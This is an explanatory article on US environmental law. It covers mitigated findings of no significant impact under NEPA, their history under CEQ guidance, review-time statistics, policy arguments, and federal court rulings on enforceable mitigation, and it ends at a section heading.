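# Mitigated findings of no significant impact and unenforced mitigation promises

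## What a mitigated finding of no significant impact is

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a United States law dating from 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their actions before deciding on them. It can also cover other parties' projects that involve a federal permit or loan. NEPA governs only procedure, so an agency that has properly studied the damage a project would do may still approve the project. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), the White House body that advises agencies on the law, repeated in *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) that NEPA does not mandate particular results.

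An agency can end an environmental assessment with a mitigated finding of no significant impact, which practitioners call a "mitigated FONSI". The agency accepts that the project would do significant harm without mitigation but decides that promised measures will bring the harm below that level, so it skips the longer environmental impact statement.

### The three levels of review

Congress wrote the levels of review into the statute in 2023, though agencies had worked with them for decades. The lowest level is the categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action that an agency has determined normally has no significant effect on the environment. Routine repair work is a typical candidate. The agency checks that the action fits the category and does not write an environmental study. According to the National Law Review's *CEQ Issues Revised Guidance on Categorical Exclusions* (2026),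 agencies use this level more than any other.

An agency prepares an environmental assessment when it does not foresee a significant effect or does not know whether there will be one. The statute (FindLaw's *42 U.S.C. § 4336*) describes the assessment as a "concise public document" that sets out the basis for either a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or a decision that an environmental impact statement is needed. The finding can be short. It gives the agency's reasons for expecting no significant effect and summarises or attaches the assessment.

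The environmental impact statement is the full study. An agency needs one only for an action with a "reasonably foreseeable significant effect on the quality of the human environment", according to *Implementation of the National Environmental Policy Act*, a memorandum Scarlett (2025) issued as CEQ's chairman. The statement has to cover the project's foreseeable effects, its unavoidable harms, and any resources the government would permanently commit. It also has to compare a reasonable range of alternatives, including doing nothing.

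An environmental impact statement takes much more work than an environmental assessment. In *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), the Council on Environmental Quality advised that an assessment should run to about 10 to 15 pages and take no more than three months, while a full statement for a large energy project would take about twelve months. These figures were hopes more than measurements. In 2025, the Supreme Court complained in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that agencies were taking ever more time to write ever longer statements. Congress had already set deadlines and page limits for both documents.

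The choice between a finding and a full statement therefore depends on whether a project's effects cross the threshold of "significant". An effect just over the threshold requires a full statement, as a catastrophic one does, and the law provides no shorter statement for moderate harm. So a sponsor whose project falls just above the threshold has a strong reason to look for measures that will bring it below, and the agency, which has to prepare the statement or supervise the work, often has the same reason.

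### Five kinds of mitigation

Mitigation is the general term for those measures. CEQ's regulations listed five kinds, and although CEQ has removed the regulations, the list still has the most useful terms for discussing mitigation. The examples here all come from an imagined road project.

| Kind | What it means | On a road project |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Leave out the harmful action, or part of it | Move the route so that it misses a wetland |
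| Minimise | Limit the size or degree of the action | Steepen the embankment so that it covers less of the wetland |
| Rectify | Repair or restore what the project damaged | Take up the contractor's temporary track and replant the ground |
| Reduce over time | Preserve and maintain through the life of the project | Clear the culverts every year so that water keeps passing under the road |
| Compensate | Replace the loss or provide a substitute | Create a new wetland somewhere else |

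The Federal Highway Administration's *NEPA and Transportation Decisionmaking* calls the order of mitigation "sequencing" and advises that road planners should try to avoid a harm first and turn to compensation last. This order makes practical sense because moving a route away from a wetland prevents the harm without anyone having to do anything further, while compensation leaves the harm in place and depends on some other measure succeeding. Whatever harm remains after all five kinds of mitigation is the residual effect, which an agency compares with the threshold when it makes a mitigated finding.

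A finding of no significant impact counts as mitigated when the agency could not honestly have made it without the promised mitigation. Agencies also attach measures to many projects whose effects were never going to be significant, and CEQ's 1981 answers encouraged them to, but those measures don't make the finding a mitigated one. If the county in the next example had promised only to plant a hedge along a road that did little harm, and then never planted it, the finding would still be correct.

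### The road and the wetland

Suppose a county wants to build a two-mile bypass. The cheapest route crosses a marsh, and the embankment would bury ten acres of it. The county needs a federal permit to fill the marsh, so the permitting agency must review the project under NEPA. The agency starts with an environmental assessment, which shows that the ten acres hold back floodwater from houses downstream and that losing them would be a significant effect. If nothing changes, the agency must prepare a full environmental impact statement before it can grant the permit.

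The county then offers to create fifteen acres of new marsh on nearby farmland. The agency redoes the analysis with the new marsh included, concludes that the remaining effect falls below the threshold, and records the county's promise in a finding of no significant impact. It then issues the permit without writing a full environmental impact statement, and construction can begin.

The road will still bury ten acres, and the agency's view of that impact has not changed. Its finding of no significant impact covers the road and the new marsh together, and neither exists when the agency signs. The permit makes the road very likely to be built but, on its own, does much less to bring about the marsh.

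An ordinary finding of no significant impact rests on forecasts of how a project will affect water, noise and wildlife, and those forecasts can be wrong. The county's finding, unlike an ordinary one, also depends on the county keeping its promises. It holds only if the county buys the farmland, digs and plants the new marsh, and keeps paying for its upkeep after the project opens, when the council has other things to spend money on. The marsh must also store floodwater about as well as the agency expected.

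CEQ drew the same distinction when it defined mitigation failure in the Council on Environmental Quality's *Final Guidance for Federal Departments and Agencies* (2011). Mitigation fails if nobody carries out the measure, or if somebody does and it is "not as effective as predicted". Either failure, CEQ wrote, "calls into question the basis for the FONSI". Since the finding needs both parts to go well, it is shakier than either part looks alone. An official who put the chance that the county builds the marsh at 80 percent, and the chance that a finished marsh does its job at 80 percent, would have to put the chance of both at 64 percent. (The figures are only for illustration.)

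Timing makes the problem worse, because the marsh disappears in the first construction season while a replacement needs years to grow in. The county also gets its permit, without a full environmental impact statement, before it has done anything in return. The county may be acting in good faith, but anybody reviewing its finding of "no significant impact" should read it more as a contract than as a measurement.

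### Mitigation in the design and mitigation promised for later

Some measures carry much less of this risk because they are part of the project itself. CEQ's 2011 guidance treated them separately, giving as examples the standard practices that control storm water and dust on construction sites. An agency describes such measures as part of the proposed action and judges significance with them already included, so it may never find the project's impacts significant.

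The county could carry the bypass over the marsh on piers. The piers would be in the drawings and the construction contract, and the county could not open the road without them. But cars could use the bypass for thirty years even if the county never turned the farmland into the replacement marsh. This difference suggests a rough test for a reviewer, which is whether the project could operate without the measure. If it could, the measure is a promise, whatever heading it appears under.

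The headings are not a reliable guide, as an example CEQ gave in 1981 shows. The permit application for a small hydroelectric dam included commitments to build fish ladders, let enough water through downstream, and replace any wetlands and wildlife habitat that the dam destroyed. CEQ treated all of this as mitigation integrated into the proposal because the commitments were binding and the applicant had made them at the outset. Yet only the ladders are part of the structure. Early, binding commitments are useful, but the downstream flow still depends on what the operator does every dry summer, and the replacement wetlands, like the county's promise, depend on future work.

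### How the practice came to be accepted

CEQ at first opposed most mitigated findings. In March 1981 it published answers to the forty questions that had come up most at meetings its staff held around the country in 1980 with federal, state and local officials. The last question was whether an agency could make a finding of no significant impact when a project's effects were significant but mitigation might reduce them.

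CEQ's answer was mostly no. An agency could count a measure only if a statute or regulation imposed it, or if the applicant or the agency had included it in the original proposal. If the measure emerged later, during the assessment, the agency should still complete the full impact statement and present both the project and the possible mitigation to the public. CEQ reasoned that decision-makers would then have all the relevant factors before them, and that the process would end in a record of decision, the formal document that closes an impact statement and makes the chosen measures enforceable. It warned agencies not to use the possibility of mitigation "as an excuse to avoid the EIS requirement". However, if mitigation led the sponsor to redefine the whole project, for instance by shrinking and moving an industrial park to keep it away from a wetland, the agency could drop the statement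 after 30 days of public comment on the new version.

Under that rule the bypass needed a full statement, because the county offered the new marsh only after the assessment had found the problem. If the county had included the same fifteen acres in its first application as a binding commitment, the agency could probably have made a finding. A drawback of the 1981 position was that identical roads with identical marshes could get different reviews depending on when the marsh was proposed, and an agency got no credit for a good measure that its assessment uncovered. But the rule also rewarded sponsors who thought about wetlands before drawing the route, and it kept late, hurried promises out of the shorter process. People who wanted a stricter rule had these advantages in mind.

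The law journal article *Off-Site Mitigation and the EIS Threshold* defended the stricter rule, arguing that only a full statement would ensure that agencies chose the safest and most effective off-site measures. It also expressed the hope that CEQ would amend its regulations so that courts could treat the 1981 position as binding. The position was weak because CEQ had presented its answers as advice that added nothing to the regulations. Agencies went on making mitigated findings. An editor's note in CEQ's copy of the answers records that courts had disagreed with the answer on mitigated findings, and that CEQ's annual report for 1987–88 promised further guidance.

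The guidance took more than twenty years to arrive. In a 1997 study of NEPA's first quarter-century, CEQ noted that agencies were increasingly using mitigation in assessments to avoid full statements. A CEQ task force recommended guidance on the practice in 2003. CEQ published a draft in February 2010, received more than sixty comments, and issued the final version in January 2011. The final version endorsed mitigated findings and expressly amended the 1981 answer. An agency could rely on a measure that came up during the assessment if the agency or the applicant committed to carrying it out and set up a mechanism to ensure that this happened. CEQ dropped its objection to timing but kept its concern about enforceability. A footnote limits the approval to cases where the process "results in enforceable mitigation measures".

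Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011), a legal commentary published the week before the guidance appeared in the Federal Register, described agencies as frequently avoiding full environmental impact statements by promising mitigation. It added that agencies did not always carry out the plans, and that even when they did, nobody could be sure the measures had worked, because agencies might not monitor them or might not publish the results. The post gives no figures, so this is an informed observer's impression, but it is consistent with CEQ's guidance, which describes participants at earlier regional meetings complaining that the parties responsible for monitoring were rarely identifiable or easy to hold to account.

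CEQ has since withdrawn its 1981 answers and its 2011 guidance, *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies*, which is now marked as withdrawn on CEQ's website. In January 2026 it finished removing its NEPA regulations, having concluded that it may lack the authority to bind other agencies, and each agency now writes its own procedures. Agencies still use mitigated findings, which the National Law Review described in 2026 as longstanding agency practice. It also reported that CEQ had extended a similar idea to categorical exclusions. Under CEQ's April 2026 guidance, an agency may modify an action to avoid the unusual circumstances that would otherwise rule out a categorical exclusion, and it then needs neither an environmental assessment nor a full impact statement.

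## Choosing between a mitigated finding and a full impact statement

The county with the bypass can get its permit in two ways. It can offer the replacement marsh and seek a mitigated finding, or it can accept that the road will do significant harm and wait for a full environmental impact statement. The permitting agency makes the formal decision, but the sponsor has a lot of influence because it decides what mitigation to offer. The law lets sponsors draft either document, provided the agency supervises the work, evaluates it independently and takes responsibility for the contents.

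### How many reviews there are and how long they take

Agencies rarely prepare full statements. In *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025), CEQ counted 1,903 final statements over those fifteen years, about 127 a year across the federal government, excluding supplements and a few other types. CEQ also estimated that agencies complete about 99 percent of reviews with an assessment or a categorical exclusion. That estimate is only a rough guide to other agencies because it comes from a 2011 report on economic stimulus projects and from Department of Transportation data.

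Assessments are harder to count. Zapatka and Landau (2026) analysed about 32,000 energy-related reviews in *NEPA by the Numbers*, written for the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit climate and energy policy group. Categorical exclusions made up 91 percent, leaving roughly 2,900 assessments and full statements combined. The dataset has near-complete records of assessments for only two agencies, the Department of Energy and the Bureau of Land Management. It has few from the Army Corps of Engineers, which would review the county's road because it issues permits to fill wetlands. Neither study separates mitigated findings from ordinary ones.

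The table below compares the legal limits with the time reviews take. The limits come from U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025), as amended to July 2025. The government-wide figure comes from CEQ, and the energy figures come from Zapatka and Landau, whose "decarbonization" group includes renewables, nuclear power and transmission lines.

| | Environmental assessment | Environmental impact statement |
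|---|---|---|
| Page limit, without citations and appendices | 75 | 150, or 300 for extraordinary complexity |
| Deadline | 1 year | 2 years |
| Deadline if the sponsor pays a fee | 180 days after payment | 1 year after the agency's notice of intent |
| Median time, all agencies, 2024 | No government-wide data | 26 months |
| Median time, decarbonization projects | 10 months | 33 months |
| Median time, solar projects | 12 months | 21 months |
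| Energy reviews within the page limit since June 2023 | 83% | 32% within 150 pages, 65% within 300 |

The assessment times are the least reliable figures here. Zapatka and Landau also give a median of 421 days, about 14 months, for standard assessments of decarbonization projects, which is hard to reconcile with their 10-month figure. They took the dates from the text of the documents, a method they describe as difficult to validate. The Department of Transportation reports an average of 9.6 months, but it counts only assessments that it both began and finished between 2021 and 2023, which excludes the slowest ones.

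Agencies now finish full statements faster. The median time was 43 months in 2019, and 41 percent of the statements finished in 2024 took two years or less. However, 15 of CEQ's 1,903 statements took between 13 and 14 years. A sponsor also has to wait for the record of decision, which typically comes 2.8 months after the final statement.

The deadlines are less strict than they look. An agency that can't meet one may set a later date in consultation with the applicant. If an agency misses a deadline, the sponsor can ask a court to enforce it, and the court will normally give the agency no more than 90 days. In a June 2025 letter to Congress, the Council on Environmental Quality (2025) listed 153 overdue assessments and two overdue statements for the previous two years. The Army Corps of Engineers accounted for 85 of the assessments. Agencies submitted these figures voluntarily. The low number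 of overdue statements means little, because even a statement begun on the day the deadlines became law would only just have come due.

### What the shorter route saves and what it gives up

Based on the medians in the table, avoiding a full statement saves a sponsor 9 months on a solar project and 23 months on decarbonization projects in general. A given sponsor will probably save less, because agencies write full statements for bigger projects, as Zapatka and Landau found for solar power, and bigger projects would take longer to review under any procedure. An assessment that supports a mitigated finding also requires more evidence than an ordinary one. Even so, a sponsor that avoids a statement pays its consultants for less work and spends less time holding land and borrowed money. The law's paid fast track costs 125 percent of the expected cost of the review, so a sponsor that uses it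 pays a higher fee for a full statement.

The saving is large enough to make the shorter route attractive even when it may fail. Suppose the county expects an assessment to take 12 months and a statement to take 26. If the assessment turns out not to support a finding, the agency has to start a statement and the total rises to 38 months. On average the county still saves time as long as the chance of failure is below about 54 percent. (This ignores the delay a lawsuit would add, and assumes the agency reuses none of the assessment.)

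Sponsors also gain a reason to look for problems early. The law journal article *The Effect of NEPA Outside the Courtroom* describes project teams discovering legal or environmental problems on a site while they can still move or redesign the project. It also describes a "tourniquet effect", in which a team finds the one or two impacts that would trigger a full statement and reduces them enough to avoid it. The county might learn from a first survey that a slightly longer route would miss most of the marsh, while changing the route still costs very little.

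The biggest loss in choosing a mitigated finding is the full statement's comparison of alternatives. The law still requires agencies to study feasible alternatives when they prepare only an assessment, but the shorter format leaves less room for them. For the bypass, an assessment will mostly cover whether the marsh on the farmland makes up for the marsh under the road, while a full statement should also cover whether the county needs this road or could widen the old one.

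Outsiders also have less say in a mitigated finding. When an agency begins a full statement, its notice must ask the public for comments on alternatives and impacts, and before the agency finishes the statement, it must consult every federal agency with legal jurisdiction or special expertise. The statute requires neither step for an assessment. CEQ's regulations used to require a 30-day public review of some findings, such as those for unprecedented projects. CEQ has since removed the regulations, and each agency now decides how much of a mitigated finding the public sees before the agency signs it.

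The full impact statement has also lost some of its advantage. Under the same regulations, an agency that completed one had to say in its record of decision whether it had adopted all practicable means of avoiding or minimising harm and, if not, why.

A mitigated finding also commits the agency to a claim that is harder to defend. After a full statement, the agency can admit that a project will do serious damage and still approve it. To make a mitigated finding, it must show that no significant damage will remain after mitigation, and a challenger needs to refute only one part of that case.

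### Why the threat of a full statement can reduce harm

Karkkainen (2002), in *Toward a smarter NEPA*, gave the best defence of mitigated findings, although he was critical of how NEPA worked. He argued that the full statement "inadvertently functions" as a penalty default, a rule that applies if the parties do nothing and that at least one of them dislikes enough to bargain its way out. Under NEPA, a sponsor avoids the full statement by reducing the project's harm.

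A full statement might cost the county $3 million in fees, staff time and delay, and the replacement marsh $2 million. The county would then save $1 million by offering the marsh, although nobody has ordered it to build one. If NEPA had only required sponsors to disclose harm on a cheap form, the county would have filled in the form and kept its $2 million. Karkkainen argues that the much-criticized clumsiness of the full statement is useful because it gives sponsors a reason to reduce harm.

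He also thought that skipping the full statement often loses less than people assume. Predictions made before a project starts are always inexact and open to dispute, so agencies protect themselves against lawsuits by writing longer statements, which are often expensive and uninformative. If that is right, a sponsor may do more good by spending its money on mitigation such as a marsh. In *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (2006), Karkkainen extended the penalty default to five examples from American environmental law, starting with Proposition 65, California's toxic chemical warning law.

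If the marsh cost $4 million, the county would choose the full statement, so the threat of a statement can't secure mitigation that costs more than going through the statement would. The threat also weakens as the gap between the two routes narrows. Congress's deadlines and page limits may have narrowed it by making full statements quicker, though they restrict assessments as well. On the figures above, the pressure should be weaker for solar developers, who face a gap of 9 months, than for sponsors of decarbonization projects generally.

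CEQ noted in its 2011 guidance that the authority for mitigation may come from laws other than NEPA, such as those behind air and water permits. The federal government has had a rule on compensating for lost wetlands since 2008, so the wetland permit might have required the county to create some new marsh whichever document the agency wrote. Karkkainen's argument is strongest for harms that no other law covers, like traffic noise on a quiet street.

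### Why a full statement can end with less mitigation

*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a Forest Service permit for a ski resort in Washington State. The Forest Service had written a full statement, but a federal appeals court held that it also had to develop the necessary mitigation before granting the permit. The Supreme Court reversed. An agency that writes a full statement must discuss mitigation in reasonable detail, because NEPA requires it to report unavoidable harm, but the law does not require it to adopt or carry out a mitigation plan.

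In 2011, CEQ acknowledged that NEPA creates no general duty to mitigate. *Perspectives on NEPA*, a law journal article that favours mandatory mitigation, notes that agencies need not carry out the measures they study in a full impact statement, yet NEPA still encourages mitigation "in a somewhat backhanded way" because courts accept mitigated findings.

The agency could therefore spend two years on a full statement for the bypass, describe the flood risk to the houses downstream, discuss a replacement marsh, and then approve the road without one. A mitigated finding would at least include a promise of fifteen acres of replacement marsh, so the shorter process can produce more mitigation on paper. But the full statement might instead persuade the agency to choose another route for the road, which would protect the original marsh without any promise.

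### The critics' objections

Rawlins (2007), in *Institutionalizing the Mitigated FONSI*, argued that the line between assessments and full statements had blurred, and that the hybrid documents had degraded NEPA and the protection it offers. Critics object that the threshold for a full statement becomes a target, since a sponsor has reason to buy only enough mitigation to get below it. The sponsor may also be drafting the assessment that estimates how far the project is from the threshold. If the forecast is as likely to be too low as too high, a project that the agency expects to land exactly on the threshold has an even chance of exceeding it.

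Defenders can reply that a project just below the line still does less harm than the same project well above it. Without the threshold, the county would have had no NEPA reason to offer any marsh. This is a persuasive argument that the threshold encourages less harmful projects, but it doesn't address the risk of error. To address that risk, an agency has to insist on a margin, so that the finding still holds if the new marsh stores somewhat less water than expected.

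Another objection is that small residual effects add up. Twenty road projects that each cause a net loss of half an acre's worth of flood storage together do as much damage as the ten-acre loss that would have required a full statement for the county's road. In 2011 guidance, the Council on Environmental Quality cited panelists who said that the lack of monitoring kept agencies from dealing with the cumulative effects of projects that had received only assessments. The problem may be growing. According to a commentary on Mondaq, a legal analysis site, the new page and time limits are pushing agencies to focus their analyses more narrowly on the project at hand.

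Writing twenty full statements might not solve this, since each would still concern one road. A better answer is a programmatic review of the whole programme or group of related projects, followed by shorter "tiered" reviews of each site. The law lets an agency rely on a programmatic review for five years without re-examining it, unless substantial new circumstances arise. Agencies rarely use this approach. Zapatka and Landau classed only 161 of 1,326 assessments and statements for decarbonization projects as programmatic or tiered. Tiered assessments took a median of 734 days, against 1,087 for a standard full statement, but the samples were small and the figures exclude the time spent on the programmatic review.

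The hardest objection to answer, which Karkkainen raised himself, is that nobody returns to check whether the mitigation worked. NEPA does not require monitoring after approval, so nothing assures the public that a project's effects stay below the threshold. The law requires no monitoring after a full statement either, but the gap does more damage to a mitigated finding, because a full statement's prediction of significant harm can hold even if the mitigation fails. Karkkainen wanted NEPA to require follow-up monitoring, with agencies adjusting mitigation as results come in, rather than a return to full statements. Audits are needed to determine how often mitigation promises fail.

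### When each route is the better choice

A mitigated finding is the better choice when a project has one or two significant effects that the sponsor can mitigate with well-understood engineering measures. The agency should also have the legal power to enforce the promise and good reason to expect the funding. CEQ's withdrawn 2011 guidance advised agencies not to rely on mitigation without both, and the advice still makes sense. The forecast impact after mitigation should leave some room below the threshold of significance. Carrying the bypass over the marsh on piers would probably meet all of these conditions, and a full statement would add a year or more for little extra protection.

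The case for a full impact statement is strongest when the main question is which project to build, or whether to build one at all, because environmental assessments are weakest at comparing alternatives. A full statement is also safer when a project has many interacting effects, when the mitigation is untried, or when its success depends on decades of upkeep by someone the agency does not control. Strong local opposition is another reason to prepare one, since opponents will want to comment and may sue if they can't.

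For the marsh on the farmland, the choice depends on facts the county can establish before it applies. If the county owns the land, has set aside money for maintenance and can show that similar marshes nearby hold enough floodwater, a mitigated finding is reasonable. If the county only intends to buy the land, the agency should write the full statement. The agency could still approve the road afterward, and the families downstream would know that the agency expected more flooding.

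## Showing that the promised mitigation will be enough

Suppose the agency accepts the county's offer of fifteen acres of new marsh, signs the finding and issues the permit, and the families downstream sue. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, a judge may overturn the finding only if the agency acted arbitrarily, capriciously or against the law. The families have to prove this, usually from the administrative record, the file of material the agency had when it decided. The judge will not consider whether the bypass is a good idea or work out how much floodwater the new marsh can hold.

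The standard favours agencies, but they still lose some cases. Judges expect an agency to take a "hard look" at the harm and explain its conclusion, and for a mitigated finding the explanation has to cover the mitigation too. The measures should be specific and mandatory, the record should contain evidence that they work, and together they should be enough to bring the effects below the threshold of significance. A finding can fail on any one of these points.

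Most of the important rulings come from the federal appeals courts, called circuits. Each circuit's decisions bind only the courts in its region, so the same assessment might be upheld in Utah and struck down in Louisiana.

### A drilling programme and a subdivision

In the D.C. Circuit's *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982), environmental groups challenged the Forest Service's approval of exploratory drilling in a Montana wilderness. The mining company ASARCO wanted to drill 36 holes in 1980 and continue at a similar rate for three more years. The drill sites would cover only about half an acre in total, but perhaps a dozen grizzly bears lived nearby, and the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the drilling was likely to jeopardise their survival.

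The agencies' biologists decided that the lost habitat mattered little and that the danger came from people and helicopters disturbing the bears where they fed and denned. ASARCO therefore had to stop drilling by 30 September each year, a month earlier than it had proposed, keep its helicopters to set corridors and hours, and remove food waste daily. Because logging and traffic disturbed the same bears, the Forest Service agreed to close roads and to reschedule or cancel timber sales. The Fish and Wildlife Service had identified the relevant sales and roads using a ten-mile travel radius, based on studies of how far grizzlies range.

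The groups argued that nobody had shown the measures would work and that they were too vague to enforce. The court rejected both arguments. The agencies had consulted biologists and reviewed research, and had adopted at least one measure for each harm they identified. ASARCO had to comply with the measures because the Forest Service had made them a condition of its approval and could suspend or revoke that approval.

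The groups also relied on CEQ's 1981 advice, which would have ruled out these measures because they were not in the original proposal. The court gave the advice little weight because CEQ had issued it informally, without the public comment that a regulation needs, and about nine months after the Forest Service approved the drilling.

The Army Corps of Engineers also had binding conditions in *O'Reilly v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2007), but it lost in the Fifth Circuit. A family wanted to build a subdivision on about 82 acres near Covington, Louisiana, nearly 40 of them wetlands. The Corps predicted serious harm, attached mitigation to the permit and made a mitigated finding. Residents sued, and the court reviewed the assessment one harm at a time.

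| Harm the Corps predicted | Mitigation it relied on | Gap in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| More flooding, from compacted and paved soil | A 100-foot planted buffer, water detention areas, a raised main road | No data or analysis to support a "minimal" effect in storms up to the 25-year level |
| Polluted runoff | The buffer, planted ditches, local rules and "Best Management Practices" | No account of what the practices were or how they would work |
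| Lost wildlife habitat | Keeping the buffer | No explanation of how it would help, and an admission that some species might disappear from the site |
| Lost wetland functions | Paying for 47.5 acres of wetland elsewhere in the same watershed | Little beyond the statement that the Corps would require compensation |
| Traffic and safety | Signs or signals that "may be required", and some improvements paid for by the developer | No definite list of improvements |

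The promises were mandatory, because the developer would have lost the permit by breaking its conditions. Some set precise terms, such as the width of the buffer and the number of acres. The Corps lost because it never explained how the measures would reduce each harm to an insignificant level. The trial judge had written that nothing in the assessment "connects the two together", and the appeals court agreed that the Corps gave only "cursory detail". The appeals court accepted that an assessment is a rough, low-budget document and that an agency need not settle every detail of its mitigation, but it could not defer to a judgement that the Corps had not explained.

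The Montana decision is also easier to accept because the drilling was temporary and the Forest Service could stop it at short notice. A subdivision is permanent, and once people live in the houses, the threat to revoke the permit for filling the wetland has little force, so much more depends on the forecast being right. The county's bypass is more like the subdivision. Its assessment should state how much floodwater the ten acres hold now, how much the new marsh will hold, and the calculation or local example behind the second figure.

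### Keeping riders off a new track

The main dispute in two similar cases was over evidence that a mitigation measure works. In each, a project cut a track through wild country, and the agency had to stop off-road riders from using it afterwards.

*Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance v. Norton*, a 2003 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, concerned the Bureau of Land Management's approval of a search for oil and gas along about 457 miles of survey lines. The company, Veritas, would drive drilling equipment along the lines and set off explosives underground. The Bureau expected this to disturb 381 acres of a project area of about 1.9 million acres. It required Veritas to rake out its tracks, reseed compacted ground and put up barriers where necessary. Veritas also had to stop drilling in certain places during migration and breeding seasons.

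The Alliance called the measures speculative, but the judge upheld the finding. A "mere listing" of measures would not have been enough, the judge held, but an assessment did not need the "reasonably complete" discussion required in a full impact statement. The Bureau had gone beyond a list by using what it learned from a similar test Veritas had carried out nearby, after which soils were expected to look normal by the following spring. It also cited studies of how soil recovers.

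Those studies gave recovery times ranging from 14 years to hundreds of years for the living crusts of tiny organisms that hold this desert's soil together. The Bureau's finding, however, had said that the remaining impacts on soil and plants would essentially disappear within three to five years. The judge reconciled the two by reading the finding as describing how the ground would look. An agency should not count on such a generous reading. A better-drafted finding would have given separate recovery times for the crusts and the visible tracks.

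The Alliance also pointed out that operators on another project had "routinely ignored" a rule against driving on wet soil. The judge did not see how one company's conduct elsewhere bore on this project, and presumed that the Bureau would enforce its own conditions. Courts commonly start from that presumption, but it is weak as a forecast, because conduct on similar projects is some of the best evidence of whether anybody will follow a rule.

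The Forest Service fared worse in the Second Circuit's *National Audubon Society v. Hoffman* (1997). It planned to log part of the Green Mountain National Forest in Vermont and extend a forest road 1.3 miles into black bear habitat. To protect the bears, it would build the extension only between 15 June and 1 September, before their critical autumn feeding season, and spare beech trees with fresh claw marks. To keep out all-terrain vehicles, it would pile earth at the end of the existing road so that riders would think the road stopped there.

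The first trial judge ordered the Forest Service to explain the reasons for its bear measures and how effective they would be. He then let the environmental groups add four affidavits on whether the mound would deter anyone. His successor ruled that the Forest Service had not considered all the relevant factors and that a proper hard look would have led it to write a full statement. The appeals court agreed that the project violated NEPA, though not the separate law on managing national forests, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the ruling, *National Audubon Society v. Hoffman* (1997).

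A mound of earth is cheap, and the Forest Service could have tested one on another closed road before relying on it. Instead, it had to submit evidence of the mound's effectiveness after the groups sued. The court allowed evidence from outside the record more readily in NEPA cases than in others, because an agency's file may not show what the agency left out. The Utah judge also considered photographs from outside the file, taken after the survey began, to see whether the Bureau had judged its measures correctly. An agency that relies on an untested measure may therefore face evidence of how the measure performed.

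### When the agency has already decided

Evidence loses much of its value if the agency reached its conclusion first. The Tenth Circuit's *Davis v. Mineta* (2002) concerned a highway project near Salt Lake City that included a new five-lane road through a public park. A city had hired an engineering firm to draft the assessment. Before doing the review, the firm agreed by contract to circulate the assessment by October 1999 and to have a signed finding of no significant impact distributed by February 2000.

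The court gave the Federal Highway Administration, which had adopted the firm's work, less deference than usual. The agency might have cured the problem by reviewing the draft independently, but its review did not go far enough. A law firm brought in to help answer public comments had warned in a memo that the assessment discussed alternatives only in conclusory terms and did not properly address building the project in phases. The agency agreed with many of the memo's points but did not fix the problems.

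The judges also disagreed with the finding itself. The road would carry at least 34,000 cars a day by 2020, according to the project's own forecast, and noise in parts of the park would triple. The judges concluded that the plaintiffs had shown both a significant impact and defects in the analysis.

Sponsors may still draft assessments. In the Utah survey case, the Bureau's own specialists reviewed several drafts, wrote separate reports and consulted other agencies, and the judge accepted this as an independent evaluation. The county should check its consultant's contract for a clause like the one in *Davis*. The contract can set a deadline for the assessment, but it should leave open whether the assessment leads to a finding of no significant impact or a full environmental impact statement.

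### Where the courts differ

Few now dispute that mitigation can support a finding of no significant impact. When the Fifth Circuit accepted this principle, it cited decisions from the D.C., Fourth, Eighth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits. Courts differ on how much harm may remain, how far a judge should trust the agency, and which findings count as mitigated.

The D.C. Circuit wrote of measures that "completely compensate" for any possible adverse impact. Taken literally, this would require reducing every harm to zero, but in the same opinion the court also asked whether the agency had reduced the impact to a minimum and whether the remaining impact was "significant", which is an easier test to meet. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah accepted measures that would only partly protect wildlife, because the remaining disturbance was temporary and affected a small share of the area.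 The safest reading is that some harm may remain if the agency identifies it and explains why it is below the threshold of significance.

An agency that prepares a full impact statement may approve a project even if significant harm will remain after mitigation. In *Japanese Village, LLC v. Federal Transit Administration* (2016), the Ninth Circuit upheld the statement for a rail tunnel under a shopping centre in Los Angeles. The transit agencies had forecast vibration of 86 decibels, above the federal criterion of 83, and noise of 51 decibels, above the criterion of 48. They adopted measures to reduce both and offered to move people out temporarily if levels still exceeded the criteria. The court repeated that NEPA does not require mitigation to compensate completely for a project's harm. An agency that expected to exceed those limits would have had much more trouble defending a mitigated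 finding.

Courts also disagree about how much to trust the mitigation of earlier projects. The Corps had already issued 72 permits within three miles of the Louisiana subdivision, covering about 401 acres of wetlands, and had required about 530 acres of compensation. The family asked the Fifth Circuit to presume that this compensation had made the earlier damage insignificant. The court refused because the Corps had given no rational basis for concluding that the actual effects of all these projects together would be insignificant. The Utah judge, by contrast, did not require the Bureau to analyse seven other projects and developments separately, including about 3,000 existing wells, because none of them depended on the survey. The Fifth Circuit's approach matters more for a place like the county's marsh, where each small loss of storage adds to the flooding downstream.

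Judges have also disagreed over which findings deserve this closer look. In the Fifth Circuit's *Atchafalaya Basinkeeper v. U.S. Army Corps of Eng'rs* (2018), the Corps argued that *O'Reilly* applied only when an agency first found a project's effects significant and then found that mitigation made them insignificant. The Corps said it had instead considered the project and its mitigation together. The majority treated the Corps's finding as an ordinary one and upheld it. A judge who wrote separately objected to varying the level of scrutiny according to how the agency had arranged its analysis.

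The objection has merit. If the county's agency considered the road and the new marsh together from the start, the families would face the same risk of flooding but might get a weaker review. The majority's distinction makes more sense for measures that are part of the design, like the piers. A careful reviewer should estimate the unmitigated effect even if the agency has not. *O'Reilly* is still useful to challengers. The Fifth Circuit later rejected another Corps finding in the same parish, for a development on about 25 acres of wetlands, because the assessment gave no reasonable basis for the finding.

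Winning such a case does not guarantee a full statement. In *O'Reilly*, the trial judge blocked the permit until the Corps wrote one, and the appeals court said this went too far. Under its rule, a judge orders a full statement only after concluding that the project may have a significant impact. If the analysis is too poor to tell, the agency can write a better assessment and issue a new finding. The permit stayed blocked in the meantime, so the residents still gained time and a right to a proper explanation.

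### What *Seven County* changed

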